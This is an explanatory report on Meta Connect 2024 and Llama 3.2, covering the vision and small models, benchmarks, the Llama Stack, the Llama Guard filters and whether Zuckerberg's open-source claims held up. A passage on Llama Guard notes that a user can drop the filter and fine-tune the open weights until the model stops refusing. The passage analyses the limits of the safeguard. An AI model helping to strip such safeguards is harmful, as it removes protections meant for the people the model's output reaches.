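# Meta Connect 2024: Llama 3.2 and Zuckerberg's case for open source AI

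## The Connect conference and Meta's Llama models in September 2024

Meta, the American company that owns Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp, held the eleventh edition of Meta Connect, its annual developer conference, on 25 and 26 September 2024. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's founder and chief executive, opened it with a keynote at the company's headquarters in Menlo Park, California. He announced a cheaper virtual-reality headset; new features for the Meta AI assistant; Orion, a prototype pair of augmented-reality glasses; and Llama 3.2, the newest of Meta's downloadable language models. He also claimed that open source was becoming the standard in AI and that Llama was "the Linux of AI", comparing it to the free operating system that companies and volunteers maintain together and that runs most of the world's servers.

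The session page for the main keynote, Meta's *Connect Keynote* (2024), lists Zuckerberg as the only speaker, though guests joined him on stage for demonstrations. Meta's *Developer Keynote* (2024) lists five speakers for the developer keynote that followed: Andrew Bosworth, chief technology officer and head of Reality Labs, the division that makes headsets and glasses; Mark Rabkin, vice president for the Quest headsets and their operating system; Aigerim Shorman, a vice president of product management; Rachad Alao, a senior director of engineering; and Chris Cox, the chief product officer. Cox was the natural person to speak for Llama because the heads of Meta's AI research lab and its generative AI team had reported to him since early 2024 (Goldman, 2024, *How Mark Zuckerberg has fully rebuilt Meta around Llama*).

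The main keynote was scheduled for 1pm Eastern time (10am in California), according to Hector's *Meta Connect 2024 live reporting* (2024). In *Meta's Frenetic Connect Keynote*, Siegler wrote that it started about 15 minutes late and lasted about 45 minutes, and he thought Zuckerberg had packed in too much. Zuckerberg began with the $299 Quest 3S headset, one minute after he walked on, according to the blog post *Meta Connect 2024* (2024). Engadget's *Meta Connect 2024 live updates* (2024) shows that he then covered Meta's virtual worlds, Meta AI and its new celebrity voices, AI versions of online creators and automatic dubbing of their videos, Llama 3.2, the Ray-Ban smart glasses and finally Orion. Llama was a small part of the show. Two of the 91 entries in Engadget's live blog concern it, and one of those is a photo caption.

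### What Zuckerberg said, and how it is known

The video of the keynote is public. TWiT's *Meta Connect 2024* (2024), a podcast episode of live commentary, links to the copy on Facebook, and Meta (2024) pointed developers to the full recordings in a recap two days later. A transcript is harder to find. The Zuckerberg Files, an archive at Marquette University, holds more than 1,700 transcripts and bibliographic records of Zuckerberg's public statements from 2004 to 2024. Anyone can consult the bibliographic data, but researchers must apply for a password to read the full transcripts. Most people therefore know the speech from reporters' quotations, which do not all match.

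Some of the differences between accounts of Zuckerberg's remarks are trivial. *Mark Zuckerberg unveils new Orion holographic smart glasses with a 'neural interface'* (Hays, 2024) quotes him describing the view through Orion as "the real world with holograms overlaid on it", while Quartz (2024) has "the physical world". Accounts also differ on whether he said "hell yes" or "hell yeah" after giving the headset's price. The difference in his line about Linux is substantive. VentureBeat has him praising open source as the best option available, then adding, "It's starting to become an industry standard, call it the Linux of AI." In Quartz's account, he says Llama has become "something of an industry standard" and "sort of like the Linux of AI".

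In VentureBeat's wording, the claim is about a way of releasing software and the change has only begun, whereas in Quartz's it is about one company's product and the change has largely happened, though "something of" softens the claim. Zuckerberg may well have said both things within a few sentences, with each outlet quoting a part. An earlier remark gives some support to VentureBeat's version. Goldman reports that on Meta's July earnings call, Zuckerberg predicted that people would look back on the previous Llama release as the point where "open-source AI started to become the industry standard", and he mentioned Linux there too. Neither wording is reliable enough to support an argument that depends on a single word, so each is best read as its outlet's version of what he said.

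Meta's written account can't replace a transcript either. VentureBeat quotes Zuckerberg calling open source "the most cost-effective customizable, trustworthy and performant option out there". The recap that Meta (2024) published the same day calls open source AI more cost-effective, customizable and trustworthy than the alternative, but only "arguably" more performant, which is a more cautious claim on the one point that benchmarks could check.

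### Weights, and three degrees of openness

All these statements depend on what "open source" means for a language model. A language model takes in text and predicts the next token, which is a word or piece of a word. Given the tokens so far, it computes a probability for every possible next token, picks one, adds it to the text and repeats. Nearly all of the computation is multiplication and addition, and the numbers it multiplies by are the model's parameters, or weights. A model with "65B" in its name has about 65 billion parameters.

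The weights start out as more or less random numbers. During training, the developer's computers run through an enormous body of text, compare the model's prediction at each point with the token that actually came next, and shift every weight slightly to make that token more probable. Meta trained the largest model in the first Llama family on 1.4 trillion tokens, according to its *Introducing LLaMA* (2023). The model's abilities are stored in the weights, and the program that runs them is short by comparison and useless without them.

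Releasing the weights means putting those numbers in a file that others can download. At two bytes per number, a common format, a 70B model takes up about 140 gigabytes. Anyone with the file and powerful enough hardware can run the model without asking the maker or sending it any data. They can also train it further on their own material, which engineers call fine-tuning. Goldman gives the example of a law firm that trains a specialised legal model and owns the result. However, if the model turns out to be good at writing phishing emails, the maker can publish a safer version but cannot remove the old one from other people's machines. The weights also do not include the training text or the code that processed it, so they are not enough to repeat the training.

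A closed model is one whose maker does not release the weights. OpenAI's GPT-4o, a leading model at the time of the keynote, is an example. Customers send text to OpenAI's servers through an app or a programming interface, and the servers send back an answer. OpenAI can watch for misuse, raise the price or retire the model, and customers have to accept its decisions.

An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone may download under its maker's licence. Llama 3.1, which Meta released two months before Connect, is an open-weight model. Businesses may use and build on it, but the licence carries restrictions, and Meta has not released the training data.

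The Open Source Initiative, the non-profit that has maintained the accepted definition of open source software since 1998, published a definition of open source AI on 28 October 2024, a month after the keynote. Under this definition, anyone must be free to use the system for any purpose without asking permission, to study how it works, to modify it and to share it, changed or unchanged. To make those freedoms practical, the maker must supply the weights, the complete code for training and running the system, and enough detail about the training data for a skilled person to build a substantially equivalent system. The definition does not always require the data itself, a concession that some open source advocates disliked. OLMo, from the Allen Institute for AI in Seattle, meets the standard because the institute published the model's weights, training code and training text.

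Llama does not meet the Open Source Initiative's definition of open source AI, as Fortune (2024) noted that December. In October, the Initiative had accused Meta of "confusing" users and "polluting" the term, and pointed out that Google and Microsoft had dropped it in favour of "open weights". Nick Clegg, then Meta's president of global affairs, told Goldman that the argument reminded him of people who insist that only vinyl is real music. He said that only a handful of scientific and low-performing models would qualify, and added, "No one has copyright IP ownership over these two English words."

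Meta called Llama open source although it fell short of the term's settled meaning in software. The Initiative's older software definition already ruled out licences that discriminate against particular users or uses, and Llama's licence discriminates against both. Clegg is right that nobody owns the phrase, and no definition for AI had been finished when Zuckerberg spoke, but Llama fell short of the older definition regardless of the newer demands about data. The practical effect depends on the user. It hardly matters to a start-up that wants to fine-tune a model for customer service, but a researcher who wants to know whether a test question was in the training text needs access to that text.

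### Llama from February 2023 to July 2024

Meta did not originally plan to give its best models away. In November 2022 its research lab, FAIR, released Galactica, an openly available language model trained on scientific texts. Scientists found that it invented references and wrote confidently about the benefits of eating crushed glass, and the researchers took the demonstration down after three days of criticism. Twelve days later OpenAI released ChatGPT.

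That experience shaped the release terms of the first Llama, which Meta announced on 24 February 2023 as LLaMA, short for Large Language Model Meta AI. The company presented it as a tool for researchers who lacked the computing power to study large models, and the licence forbade commercial use. Academics, public bodies, civil society groups and industrial laboratories could apply for the weights, and Meta decided case by case. When asked why the lab had become so cautious, Yann LeCun, Meta's chief AI scientist, said that the last time "people threw vitriol at our face".

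The restriction lasted about a week. On 3 March somebody uploaded the weights to a file-sharing network, a link appeared on the message board 4chan, and copies spread faster than Meta could get them taken down. Security researchers predicted a wave of personalised spam, and in June two US senators wrote to Zuckerberg to criticise the release. But LeCun told Goldman that developers also wrote to Meta, in numbers that surprised its leaders, to ask for a model they could legally build on.

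That summer, people inside Meta argued over whether to release the next version widely on purpose, as had already happened by accident with the previous one. LeCun and Joelle Pineau, who ran FAIR, favored a wide release. They thought outside developers would improve the model faster and more cheaply than Meta could alone, when the company appeared to be well behind its rivals. Other executives asked how Meta would ever charge for something customers expected for free, and whether it would be legally liable if someone used the model for a hacking spree. Zuckerberg decided to release it. Llama 2 came out on 18 July 2023, "free for research and commercial use" (Meta, 2023), with Microsoft as preferred partner. However, Meta kept the training data to itself and restricted use by companies with more than 700 million monthly users, a threshold that only a few of its biggest competitors could reach.

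The next two releases kept that arrangement and changed the scale.

| Release | Date | Sizes (parameters) | Training text (tokens) | Text the model can take in at once (tokens) | Terms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA | 24 February 2023 | 7B, 13B, 33B, 65B | 1 to 1.4 trillion | 2,048 | Research only, by application |
| Llama 2 | 18 July 2023 | 7B, 13B, 70B | 2 trillion | 4,096 | Free download, commercial use with restrictions |
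| Llama 3 | 18 April 2024 | 8B, 70B | about 15 trillion | 8,192 | As Llama 2, with small changes |
| Llama 3.1 | 23 July 2024 | 8B, 70B, 405B | about 15 trillion | 128,000 | As Llama 3, and developers may train other models on its output |

Between Llama 2 and Llama 3, Meta increased the number of training tokens more than sevenfold but kept the larger model at 70B parameters. This suits a company that gives its models away. Meta pays for training once, but everyone who runs the model pays for its size each time they use it, so training a smaller model for longer makes it cheaper for the people Meta wanted to attract.

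The 405B version of Llama 3.1 was the exception, built to compete with the best closed models. Goldman writes that it matched or outperformed the top models from OpenAI and Anthropic on several benchmarks. No earlier Llama had come so close, and Zuckerberg published a long letter in defence of open source on the day of the release. At two bytes per number, the model's weights take up some 810 gigabytes. A server with eight of Nvidia's H100 chips, then the usual equipment of an AI data centre, has only 640 gigabytes of memory, so Meta had to supply a compressed version that would fit. Even the 8B model was hard to fit on a phone. All three sizes worked with text alone, while the leading closed models could already answer questions about a photograph or a chart.

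## How the four Llama 3.2 models were made and how they scored

Llama 3.2 added two models that accept images along with text (11B and 90B) and two text-only models small enough to run on a phone (1B and 3B). Meta built all four from Llama 3.1, adding parts to make the larger two and removing parts to make the smaller two.

### How the vision models read an image

A language model represents each token as a list of numbers (4,096 in the 8B model) and passes these lists through a stack of layers. The self-attention part of each layer adds information from earlier tokens to each token's list. This is how the list for the word "it" comes to include information about what "it" refers to.

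Images enter by a separate route, which Meta described in July in *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), its technical paper on the Llama 3 family. Meta's *Model Cards & Prompt formats* refers developers to that paper. An image encoder, a network of about 850 million parameters, cuts the picture into square patches. In the 11B model, an image of 560 by 560 pixels becomes a grid of 40 by 40 patches, according to *Diagnosing Bottlenecks in Data Visualization Understanding by Vision-Language Models* (2025), a study of how such models read charts. The encoder then turns each patch into a list of numbers. Meta trained it on 2.5 billion pairs of images and text so that its output for a picture would line up with the matching words. Encoders trained this way lose fine detail about where things are in the picture, so Meta also uses the output of five intermediate layers, for a total of 7,680 numbers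 per patch.

New cross-attention layers carry this information into the language model. Cross-attention is the same operation as self-attention, except that the text tokens draw on the image patches instead of on each other:

$$\text{CrossAttention}(X, Z) = \text{softmax}\left(\frac{(XW_Q)(ZW_K)^\top}{\sqrt{d}}\right) ZW_V$$

Here X holds the text tokens, one per row, and Z holds the image patches, resized to match. The three W matrices are learned weights. Multiplying X by the first gives each token a "query", and multiplying Z by the other two gives each patch a "key" and a "value". The product of queries and keys scores how well each patch matches each token. Dividing by the square root of d, the length of a query, keeps the scores in a workable range, and the softmax function turns them into proportions that add up to one. Each token then receives an average of the patches' values, weighted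 by those proportions. If someone asks which month had the best sales, the question's tokens might draw mostly on the patches that show the tallest bar in a chart. The model then adds the result to the token's own numbers.

Meta put one cross-attention layer after every fourth self-attention layer. It trained the new layers and the encoder on about 6 billion image-text pairs, then on roughly 500 million better examples at higher resolution. Neither stage changed the original Llama weights. For the chat versions, Meta swapped in the weights of the chat-tuned Llama, left those unchanged too, and trained the added parts on conversations about images. According to Meta's model card, *Llama 3.2 11B Vision*, the training took 2.02 million hours of computing on Nvidia H100 chips, almost 1.8 million of them for the 90B model.

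Freezing the weights kept the text behaviour intact. If a user sends no image, the cross-attention layers have no patches to attend to, so the model skips them and runs as Llama 3.1 with its original weights. In the published results, the 11B and the Llama 3.1 8B both score 51.9 on MATH (competition problems), 32.8 on GPQA (graduate science questions) and 68.9 on MGSM (school mathematics in several languages). A company with a working product on the 8B could therefore switch to the 11B without testing all its text features again. This guarantee does not cover prompts that contain an image. At release, the vision models could not call outside tools in response to an image, and Meta supported questions about images only in English.

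The added parts also explain the models' odd sizes. The 11B has 10.6 billion parameters, about 2.6 billion more than the text model inside it. The encoder accounts for 0.85 billion of these, and eight cross-attention layers account for nearly all the rest. The 90B has 88.8 billion parameters, about 18 billion more than the 70B. Its encoder is no bigger than the 11B's, but it has twenty cross-attention layers, each about four times as large because the 70B represents every token with a longer list of numbers. Meta had also tried the design on the 405B model, where the cross-attention layers alone had about 100 billion parameters, but did not include that version in the release.

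Adding vision to a finished language model may make visual information harder for the model to use. *Diagnosing Bottlenecks in Data Visualization Understanding by Vision-Language Models* tested the 11B on scatter plots, asking for the distance between two points. Its answers were usually within one unit, though it sometimes gave 5 or 6 for points one unit apart. The paper also used linear probes, which are simple classifiers trained to read a quantity directly from a network's internal numbers. Probes on the encoder recovered the distance every time, while probes on the language model failed, so the distance was not as readable in the language model as it was in the encoder. This doesn't show that freezing the language model's weights caused the problem, since nobody compared the 11B with an otherwise identical model trained without freezing them. The 11B also answers such questions by reading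 off coordinates and applying the distance formula. Supplying the correct coordinates did not improve its answers, which suggests that some of the errors are in the arithmetic.

### Pruning and distillation

Meta made the 1B and 3B models from Llama 3.1 8B. It first applied structured pruning, which removes whole units of a network, such as layers or rows of a weight matrix, rather than scattered individual weights. The result is a smaller network that needs no special software. The 8B has 32 layers, the 3B has 28 and the 1B has 16. Meta's announcement post, *Llama 3.2* (2024), says the company pruned in a single pass but doesn't explain how it chose what to remove.

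Pruning damages a model, and Meta repaired the damage with distillation, in which a small "student" model learns from the output of a larger "teacher". In ordinary training, the only lesson at each point in a text is which token actually came next. A teacher gives a probability for every token in the vocabulary. After "The capital of Australia is", it might put 90% on "Canberra" and 6% on "Sydney", and the student learns that the second answer is a tempting mistake and that "banana" is not. Meta has not published its exact formula, but the standard loss, the quantity that training reduces, is:

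$$L = -\sum_t \sum_v p_{\text{teacher}}(v \mid x_{<t}) \, \log p_{\text{student}}(v \mid x_{<t})$$

The sums run over every position t in the text and every token v in the vocabulary, and x with the subscript stands for the text before that position. The loss is lowest when the student's probabilities equal the teacher's. Meta used both the 8B and the 70B as teachers, on up to 9 trillion tokens of text. Even with a head start from the 8B, training the students took about 830,000 chip-hours, and computing the teachers' outputs took another 86,000, according to ModelCloud's *Llama3.2 1B Instruct*, a copy of Meta's model card for the small models.

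### What fits on a phone

The memory that the weights need is the number of parameters times the bits per weight, divided by eight to get bytes.

| Model | Parameters | At 16 bits per weight | At 4 bits per weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1B | 1.23 billion | 2.5 GB | 0.6 GB |
| 3B | 3.21 billion | 6.4 GB | 1.6 GB |
| 11B | 10.6 billion | 21.2 GB | 5.3 GB |
| 90B | 88.8 billion | 177.6 GB | 44.4 GB |

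A good phone in 2024 had 8 to 12 GB of memory, which the operating system and every open app had to share. With 16-bit weights, the 1B model fits and the 3B model barely does. On a OnePlus 12, a high-end Android phone, Meta measured the 3B model using 7.4 GB of memory and producing 7.6 tokens a second after a three-second wait.

The practical solution is quantization, which rounds each weight so that it takes fewer bits. Four bits allow only 16 values, so small groups of weights share a scaling factor to reduce rounding errors. Meta released only 16-bit weights at Connect, and the phone demonstrations in its announcement used a quantized model that it had not released. People outside Meta had compressed versions available by the day of the keynote, when Willison (2024), in *Llama 3.2*, reported downloading them through Ollama, a program for running models on a personal computer. The 3B took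 2 GB and the 1B took 1.3 GB. He asked the 1B to describe one of his codebases and found the answer incomplete but "way better than I would ever expect from a model of that size".

Meta released official quantized versions on 24 October. *Introducing quantized Llama models with increased speed and a reduced memory footprint* (2024) reports that they cut file size by 56% on average and memory use by 41%. On the same OnePlus phone, one version of the 3B needed 3.7 GB of memory and produced about 20 tokens a second. Its memory use was more than double the 1.6 GB in the table, partly because Meta kept the first and last layers at 8 bits and partly because a running model needs working memory. Meta described the loss of accuracy as slight. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam across dozens of subjects, this version's score fell only from 63.4 to 62. On a test of calling software tools, it fell from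 67.0 to 60.1, a drop that a developer building a phone assistant would notice.

Long inputs also take up memory, because a model stores keys and values for every token it has read. Meta advertised that the small models could take in 128,000 tokens at once. *LLaMA 3.2 3B Instruct*, a guide to running the model as a single file, puts the extra memory at 3.4 GB for 8,192 tokens and 16.4 GB for the full length. For the 1B, *LLaMA 3.2 1B Instruct* gives 1.2 GB and 5 GB. The full length was therefore suited to laptops and servers, and Meta limited its own quantized versions to about 8,000 tokens.

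### The scores, as of 2024

Meta tested the models on more than 150 sets of questions. It called the vision models "competitive" on image tasks with Claude 3 Haiku and GPT-4o mini, the small, cheap models from Anthropic and OpenAI. The clearest comparison supports that description. On MMMU, a set of college-level problems with diagrams, charts and photographs, the 90B model scored 60.3 and the 11B scored 50.7. When OpenAI launched GPT-4o mini in July, it reported 59.4 for that model and 50.2 for Claude 3 Haiku. The 90B's lead over GPT-4o mini amounts to about eight of the test's 900 questions.

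Against the same companies' stronger models, the picture depends on the task. The figures for the closed models here come from Meta's July paper.

| Test (2024 scores, %) | Llama 3.2 11B | Llama 3.2 90B | GPT-4o | Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMMU (college-level problems) | 50.7 | 60.3 | 69.1 | 68.3 |
| ChartQA (questions about charts) | 83.4 | 85.5 | 85.7 | 90.8 |
| AI2 Diagram (science diagrams) | 91.1 | 92.3 | 94.2 | 94.7 |
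| DocVQA (scanned documents) | 88.4 | 90.1 | 92.8 | 95.2 |

The 90B is close behind on reading charts and documents, and eight or nine points behind on tests that require reasoning about what it has read. The 11B scores almost as well as the 90B on the reading tests, at an eighth of the size. Both score much lower on a version of the MMMU problems that puts the question inside the image. The 11B drops from 33.0 to 23.7 and the 90B from 45.2 to 33.8.

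Outside results suggest that Meta's numbers were accurate but that other open-weight models were at least as good. Vals AI, which runs its own tests, measured the 11B at 50.3 on MMMU, almost exactly Meta's figure. It also ranked the model last of the 26 on its list, though that list is undated and probably includes later models. The French company Mistral had released Pixtral, a 12B vision model, earlier in September. Weights & Biases' *Meta Releases MultiModal Llama 3.2* put Pixtral ahead of the 11B on general questions about photographs (78.6 to 75.2) and on documents (90.7 to 88.4), but behind on charts (81.8 to 83.4). Mistral's paper on Pixtral, published in October, reported that it also outperformed the 90B. The Allen Institute for AI released its Molmo vision models on the day of the keynote, and the 72B version came second to GPT-4o in the institute's test of human preferences.

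Reviewers disagreed about how Meta's models compared with Qwen2-VL, a family of vision models from the Chinese company Alibaba. The Decoder's *Meta's new Llama 3.2 brings tiny models to mobile devices* judged them on a par, while *Llama Herd Expands*, in the newsletter The Batch, placed Meta's well behind. The scores collected in LLM Stats' *Model Comparison* fall between the two. The 72B Qwen model leads Meta's 90B by 88.3 to 85.5 on charts and by only a point, 46.2 to 45.2, on MMMU-Pro, a harder version of MMMU. Since the Qwen model also has 17 billion fewer parameters, anyone choosing a model to download in September 2024 had little reason to prefer the 90B for images.

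Meta had a stronger case for its small text models. It compared the 3B with Google's Gemma 2 2.6B and Microsoft's Phi-3.5-mini, and claimed that the 3B beat both at following instructions, summarising, rewriting prompts and using tools. That list omits general knowledge, where Microsoft had reported an MMLU score of 69 for its slightly larger Phi, against 63.4 for the 3B. But Meta's tasks are also the ones a phone assistant needs to do, and the 3B lost surprisingly little on them compared with the model it was derived from.

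| Test (2024 scores, %) | 1B | 3B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU (general knowledge) | 49.3 | 63.4 | 69.4 |
| IFEval (following instructions) | 59.5 | 77.4 | 80.4 |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 44.4 | 77.7 | 84.5 |
| BFCL V2 (calling tools) | 25.7 | 67.0 | 67.1 |

The 3B matches the 8B at calling tools, but the 1B scores far lower. Meta's announcement recommended both the 1B and the 3B for tool use, with the example of an app that reads a user's last ten messages and sends calendar invitations. On these figures, only the 3B is suited to that job. Meta claimed only that the 1B was "competitive with Gemma", and it is much better suited to rewriting and summarising text.

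Small open-weight models have since beaten all these scores. LLM Stats lists Alibaba's Qwen3-VL 32B at 68.1 on MMMU-Pro, compared with 45.2 for Llama 3.2 90B. Meta's own 30B Muse Glimmer, released in August 2026, runs in under 20 GB. It beat rivals of similar size on half of about two dozen tests, according to SiliconANGLE's *Meta releases open-source Muse Glimmer model with 30B parameters* (2026).

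### Chris Cox and the Llama Stack

A product built on Llama needs more than the downloaded weights. It also needs a way to look up documents and put the relevant passages in the prompt (retrieval-augmented generation), connections to outside tools, memory of earlier conversations, safety checks and a server to run it all. In the developer keynote, Chris Cox said developers had complained that Meta was "throwing these models over the wall" and leaving them to build the rest, and he presented the Llama Stack as Meta's answer.

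The Llama Stack has two parts. The first is a set of standard programming interfaces, which Meta had published for comment in July. They define how an application requests a document search, a tool call or an answer from the model, regardless of which software handles the request. The second part, new at Connect, is a set of "distributions", software packages that implement those interfaces together and give the application a single address for its requests. Meta offered one for a single computer, built with Ollama, others for the cloud services of Amazon, Databricks, Fireworks and Together AI, one for companies' own Dell servers, and one for iPhones and iPads. Meta also provided a command-line tool and code libraries for Python, JavaScript, Kotlin and Swift.

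In principle, a developer could build an application on a laptop and move it to Amazon's servers without rewriting it. This addresses the complaint from Cox's developers more directly than another model would have, because the work they objected to was mostly the same for everyone. But Meta wrote the interfaces around its own models, and they save work only where a provider supports them. At launch the phone version did not support Android, even though Meta had worked with Qualcomm and MediaTek, the main suppliers of Android chips, to run the small models on their hardware.

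### Llama Guard and the limits of a filter

Meta also released two new versions of Llama Guard, its safety filter. *Llama Guard* (Inan, Upasani and colleagues, 2023) introduced the first version, a Llama 2 7B model trained to classify conversations instead of continuing them. The application sends the user's message to the filter before the main model processes it. The filter labels the message safe or unsafe, with a category if it is unsafe, and the application acts on that label. The application can then check the main model's answer the same way before showing it to the user.

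Llama Guard 3 11B Vision extends this to prompts that contain images. Meta trained it from the 11B vision model to recognise 13 kinds of hazard, using a list from the industry group MLCommons. According to *Llama Guard 3 Vision* (2024), it is harder to fool when it checks answers than when it checks prompts. An attacker controls every word and pixel of the prompt and can disguise a request, but a harmful answer has to be readable to be useful, so the filter can read it too. Checking answers is therefore the better choice for a developer who can run only one check.

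The other new filter, Llama Guard 3 1B, is for phones. Meta pruned and quantized it from 2,858 MB to 438 MB, because a filter as large as the model it guards would cancel the benefit of using a small model. *Llama Guard 3-1B-INT4* (Fedorov, Plawiak and colleagues, 2024) reports that the compressed filter generated at least 30 tokens a second on an ordinary Android processor and classified about as well as the full-size one, or better.

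These filters protect developers who want protection, such as a shop whose customers try to make its chatbot say something vile. Meta says in its model card that Llama is not meant to run alone and that developers are expected to add safeguards. But Llama Guard is a separate program, and the main model runs just as well without it. With a closed model, the maker runs the filter on its own servers and the customer cannot switch it off. Someone who downloads the 11B model to produce material that Llama Guard blocks can leave the filter out and also train the model further until it stops refusing. Meta's acceptable use policy forbids removing safety measures, but Meta cannot see what a model does on another person's computer.

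## The claim that open source was becoming the industry standard

VentureBeat reported that Zuckerberg said open source was "starting to become an industry standard", while Quartz reported that he said Llama was already "something of an industry standard". Whether either claim is true depends on what "standard" means. A standard can be the product most people use, such as Windows on office computers. It can also be a technical format that other companies' products work with, such as USB, or the offer that competitors have to match on price and quality, whichever product customers buy.

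Llama came closest to being an industry standard in the technical sense, though mainly among open-weight models. The program llama.cpp, which is popular for running models on ordinary computers, began as a way to run the first LLaMA and now runs models from many other makers. But most applications send requests to models in a format that came from OpenAI. By 2024, Ollama and many companies that hosted Llama accepted this format so that customers could switch from GPT-4o without rewriting their software. Meta was trying to set its own standard with the Llama Stack, but OpenAI, a closed lab, had already set one.

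Zuckerberg supported his claim by saying that open source "is going to be — already is" the cheapest, most customizable, most trustworthy and best-performing option, and that closed labs were "trying to slash their prices to compete with Llama". He was more careful with investors a month later, saying on Meta's *Third Quarter 2024 Results Conference Call* (2024) that open source "will be" the best option on all these counts and that Llama was "quickly becoming a standard".

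### Why Meta wanted others to use Llama

Zuckerberg had explained Meta's interest in open source AI in a letter of 23 July 2024, *Open Source AI Is the Path Forward*. Meta reaches most of its users through phones that other companies control, and he complained that Apple taxed developers, applied arbitrary rules and blocked features Meta wanted to ship. He did not want Meta's AI products to depend on a competitor in the same way.

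That is a reason for Meta to own a good model, but not to give it away. Zuckerberg also argued that a model used by one company would never attract the tools, efficiency improvements and specialised chips that develop around a widely used one. He thought Meta would lose little by releasing its model, partly because it did not make its money by selling access to models. Engadget's *Is Mark Zuckerberg flip flopping on open source AI?* also quotes his prediction that competition would stay so close that releasing any one model would not give away "a massive advantage".

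On the October call, Zuckerberg explained this in terms of cost. Meta had published its data centre hardware designs through the Open Compute project, and other companies adopted them and suggested improvements, which saved Meta money. He saw the same thing beginning to happen with Llama, as Nvidia and AMD tuned their chips to run it well. If an outsider found a way to run Llama 20% more efficiently, Meta could use it too, which would matter to a company expecting to spend $38 billion to $40 billion on capital investment that year.

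In July, The Star's *Mark Zuckerberg, AI's 'open source' evangelist* (2024) reported a less flattering explanation from doubters, that Meta had come late to AI and was trying to disrupt the field with a free product. Both explanations can be true, and under either one Meta gains more as more companies adopt Llama, so Zuckerberg had a commercial reason to tell developers that everyone was already choosing it. The savings also depend on developers choosing Llama in particular, because if they settle on an open-weight model from Alibaba, chipmakers will tune their chips for that model.

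### Did Llama force prices down?

Closed labs were cutting prices in 2024. The table lists the main changes in dollars per million tokens, first for text sent to the model and then for text it produces.

| Date in 2024 | Company | Change |
|---|---|---|
| 6 May | DeepSeek (China) | Launches the open-weight DeepSeek-V2 at $0.14 / $0.28 |
| 13 May | OpenAI | Launches GPT-4o at $5 / $15, half the price of GPT-4 Turbo |
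| 18 July | OpenAI | Launches GPT-4o mini at $0.15 / $0.60 |
| 23 July | Meta | Releases Llama 3.1, including the 405B |
| 2 August | DeepSeek | Cuts the price of repeated input to $0.014 |
| 6 August | OpenAI | Offers a new version of GPT-4o at $2.50 / $10 |
| 12 August | Google | Cuts Gemini 1.5 Flash from $0.35 / $1.05 to $0.075 / $0.30 |
| 24 September | Google | Announces a cut in Gemini 1.5 Pro from $3.50 / $10.50 to $1.25 / $5 |

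The best evidence for Zuckerberg's case is OpenAI's GPT-4o price cut on 6 August, two weeks after Meta released the first open-weight model that could compete with GPT-4o. TIME also reported that Meta's strategy had put financial pressure on competitors.

But OpenAI launched GPT-4o mini five days before Llama 3.1 came out, and it had been lowering prices since 2023, when no Llama model was close to OpenAI's best. Google's new prices for Flash were exactly half those of GPT-4o mini, which suggests that Google was watching OpenAI. In China, the launch of an open-weight model from DeepSeek, not Llama, set off a price war that drew in Alibaba and Baidu within weeks. Closed labs also had a reason to cut prices even without open competitors, because cheaper models sell more. The newsletter Towards AI noted that use of OpenAI's API doubled in the five weeks after GPT-4o mini appeared. Llama was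 probably one of several causes, and I think competition between OpenAI and Google mattered more.

The cuts also weakened the claim that open models were the cheapest. In his July letter, Zuckerberg wrote that developers could run Llama 3.1 405B on their own machines for about half the cost of GPT-4o. Two weeks later, OpenAI halved GPT-4o's input price and cut its output price by a third. If Zuckerberg's estimate was right, the saving fell from 50% to between zero and 25%, depending on how much of a customer's bill was for output. Among lower-priced models, hosting companies charged around 90 cents per million tokens for Llama 3.1 70B, more than OpenAI charged for GPT-4o mini. Llama could still save money for a company with steady demand and its own hardware, but often not for a small company paying by the token.

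The price advantage of open models is clearer now. BNN Bloomberg's *Meta launches new AI model as Zuckerberg champions open-weight push* (2026) reports that open-weight models are typically cheaper than the leading closed ones, and that businesses are interested in them partly because their AI bills are growing.

### What the download figures measure

VentureBeat reported that Meta said Llama 3.1 had achieved "10X growth" in a little over two months. The figure seems to come from Meta's blog post of 29 August 2024, *With 10x growth since 2023, Llama is the leading engine of AI*. The post gave two tenfold increases, but neither was for Llama 3.1 alone.

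Meta reported in a post that total downloads of all Llama models from Hugging Face, the main site for sharing open-weight models, were approaching 350 million, more than ten times the total a year earlier. But Llama 2 was only six weeks old a year earlier, so almost any successful model would have shown a large multiple. Meta also reported "more than 20 million" downloads in the latest month. If the total rose from under 35 million to nearly 350 million in a year, the monthly average was about 26 million. Unless Meta was rounding down heavily, downloads in the month after its biggest release were below the average for the year.

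Downloads are a poor measure of use. Hugging Face counts requests for files, so a system that fetches a model every time it starts a new server adds to the count each time, while a bank that downloads the weights once and serves a million customers adds only one. Closed models such as GPT-4o can't be downloaded, so download counts can't be used to tell whether developers were choosing Llama over them.

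Meta's other tenfold increase is more informative because it counts tokens processed. Monthly use of Llama grew tenfold from January to July 2024 at "some of our largest cloud service providers". Meta did not name the providers or give the number of tokens. For its major cloud partners as a group, it reported only that use more than doubled from May through July, which is still fast growth. The users included large companies such as Shopify, which was running 40 to 60 million requests a day through LLaVA, a vision model that outside researchers had built on Llama.

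Meta's *The future of AI* (2024) reported 650 million downloads of Llama and its "derivatives", the modified versions that other people publish, by December, twice as many as three months earlier. That implies an earlier total of 325 million, which is less than Meta had given in August for Llama alone, so the doubling may partly come from counting more models. In the same post, Meta described making Llama the industry standard as work for 2025.

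If the industry standard is what most people use, open source was not the standard in 2024 and is not now. Meta's August 2024 post cited a survey in which Llama was the second most considered model, behind an unnamed competitor. Menlo Ventures, an investment firm with a stake in Anthropic, estimated that open models handled 19% of companies' AI work around the start of 2025 and 13% by mid-2025. *Meta launches new open-weight AI models, as Mark Zuckerberg knocks U.S. 'restrictions'* (Nolan, 2026) describes an American market "increasingly dominated" by companies that sell closed models. In Meta's August 2026 essay *The Future is for Everyone*, Zuckerberg predicts only that open source will make up "a large percent" of AI use worldwide.

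### Performance and control

Open models were not the best performers on the day of the keynote either. Llama 3.1 405B had come close to the leading closed models in July, but on 12 September OpenAI released o1-preview, a model trained to reason at length before answering. It was far ahead of every Llama on hard mathematics and science. DeepSeek's R1, an open-weight model, caught up about four months later.

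In late 2026 the best open-weight models are Chinese, and they still trail the best closed models by some months. BNN Bloomberg lists Moonshot's Kimi K3, Alibaba's Qwen3.8-Max and DeepSeek's V4-Flash as the leaders and says they rival the top American systems. They are good enough to worry closed labs. Zuckerberg's forecast has held up best if "standard" means competitive with closed models, although this is mostly the work of Chinese companies.

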